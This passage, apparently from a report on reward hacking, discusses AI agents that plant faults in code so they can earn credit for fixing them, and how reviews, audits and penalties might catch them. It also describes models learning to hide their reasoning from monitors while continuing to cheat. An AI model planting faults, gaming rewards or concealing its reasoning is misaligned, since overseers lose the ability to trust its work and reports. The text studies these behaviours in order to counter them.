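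Planted faults would be harder to find than the tricks on CAISI's list. The breakage and the repair may be in different transcripts, weeks apart, and ordinary maintenance has no official solution to compare with. A reviewer would need both transcripts, the history of the code and the record of which fixes earned credit. The reviewer could then search for an agent that changes a working function for no apparent reason and later goes straight to the faulty line without investigating.

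Developers should be careful about using such reviews as a training signal. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach it to hide its reasoning and keep cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concludes from the recent evidence that penalties in training still reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. As a precaution, developers can keep some audits out of training so that the model never learns to satisfy them.

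### Which measures have been tested on agents?

Researchers have tested trip wires, transcript reviews, separate reviewers, safety leads and adaptive rewards on language models, but only against other kinds of misbehaviour. The net score has been tested on a small scale in Osei's cleaning world, where the agent learned to hide dirt but could not add any. As ways to stop agents planting faults, only argument supports the charge for traced faults, delayed credit, caps, random assignment of repairs, decoys, seeded faults and comparisons between services.

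Researchers could start by testing the audit inequality, because it makes a precise prediction. They could tell agents that an audit traces a quarter of planted faults, and vary the penalty from 0 to 8 points. Agents that plant faults for credit should do so when the penalty is 3 points and stop when it is 5. If repairs of faults the agents created fall steadily as the penalty rises, with no sudden drop around 4, the agents are more likely to be taking more care than to have stopped planting faults.
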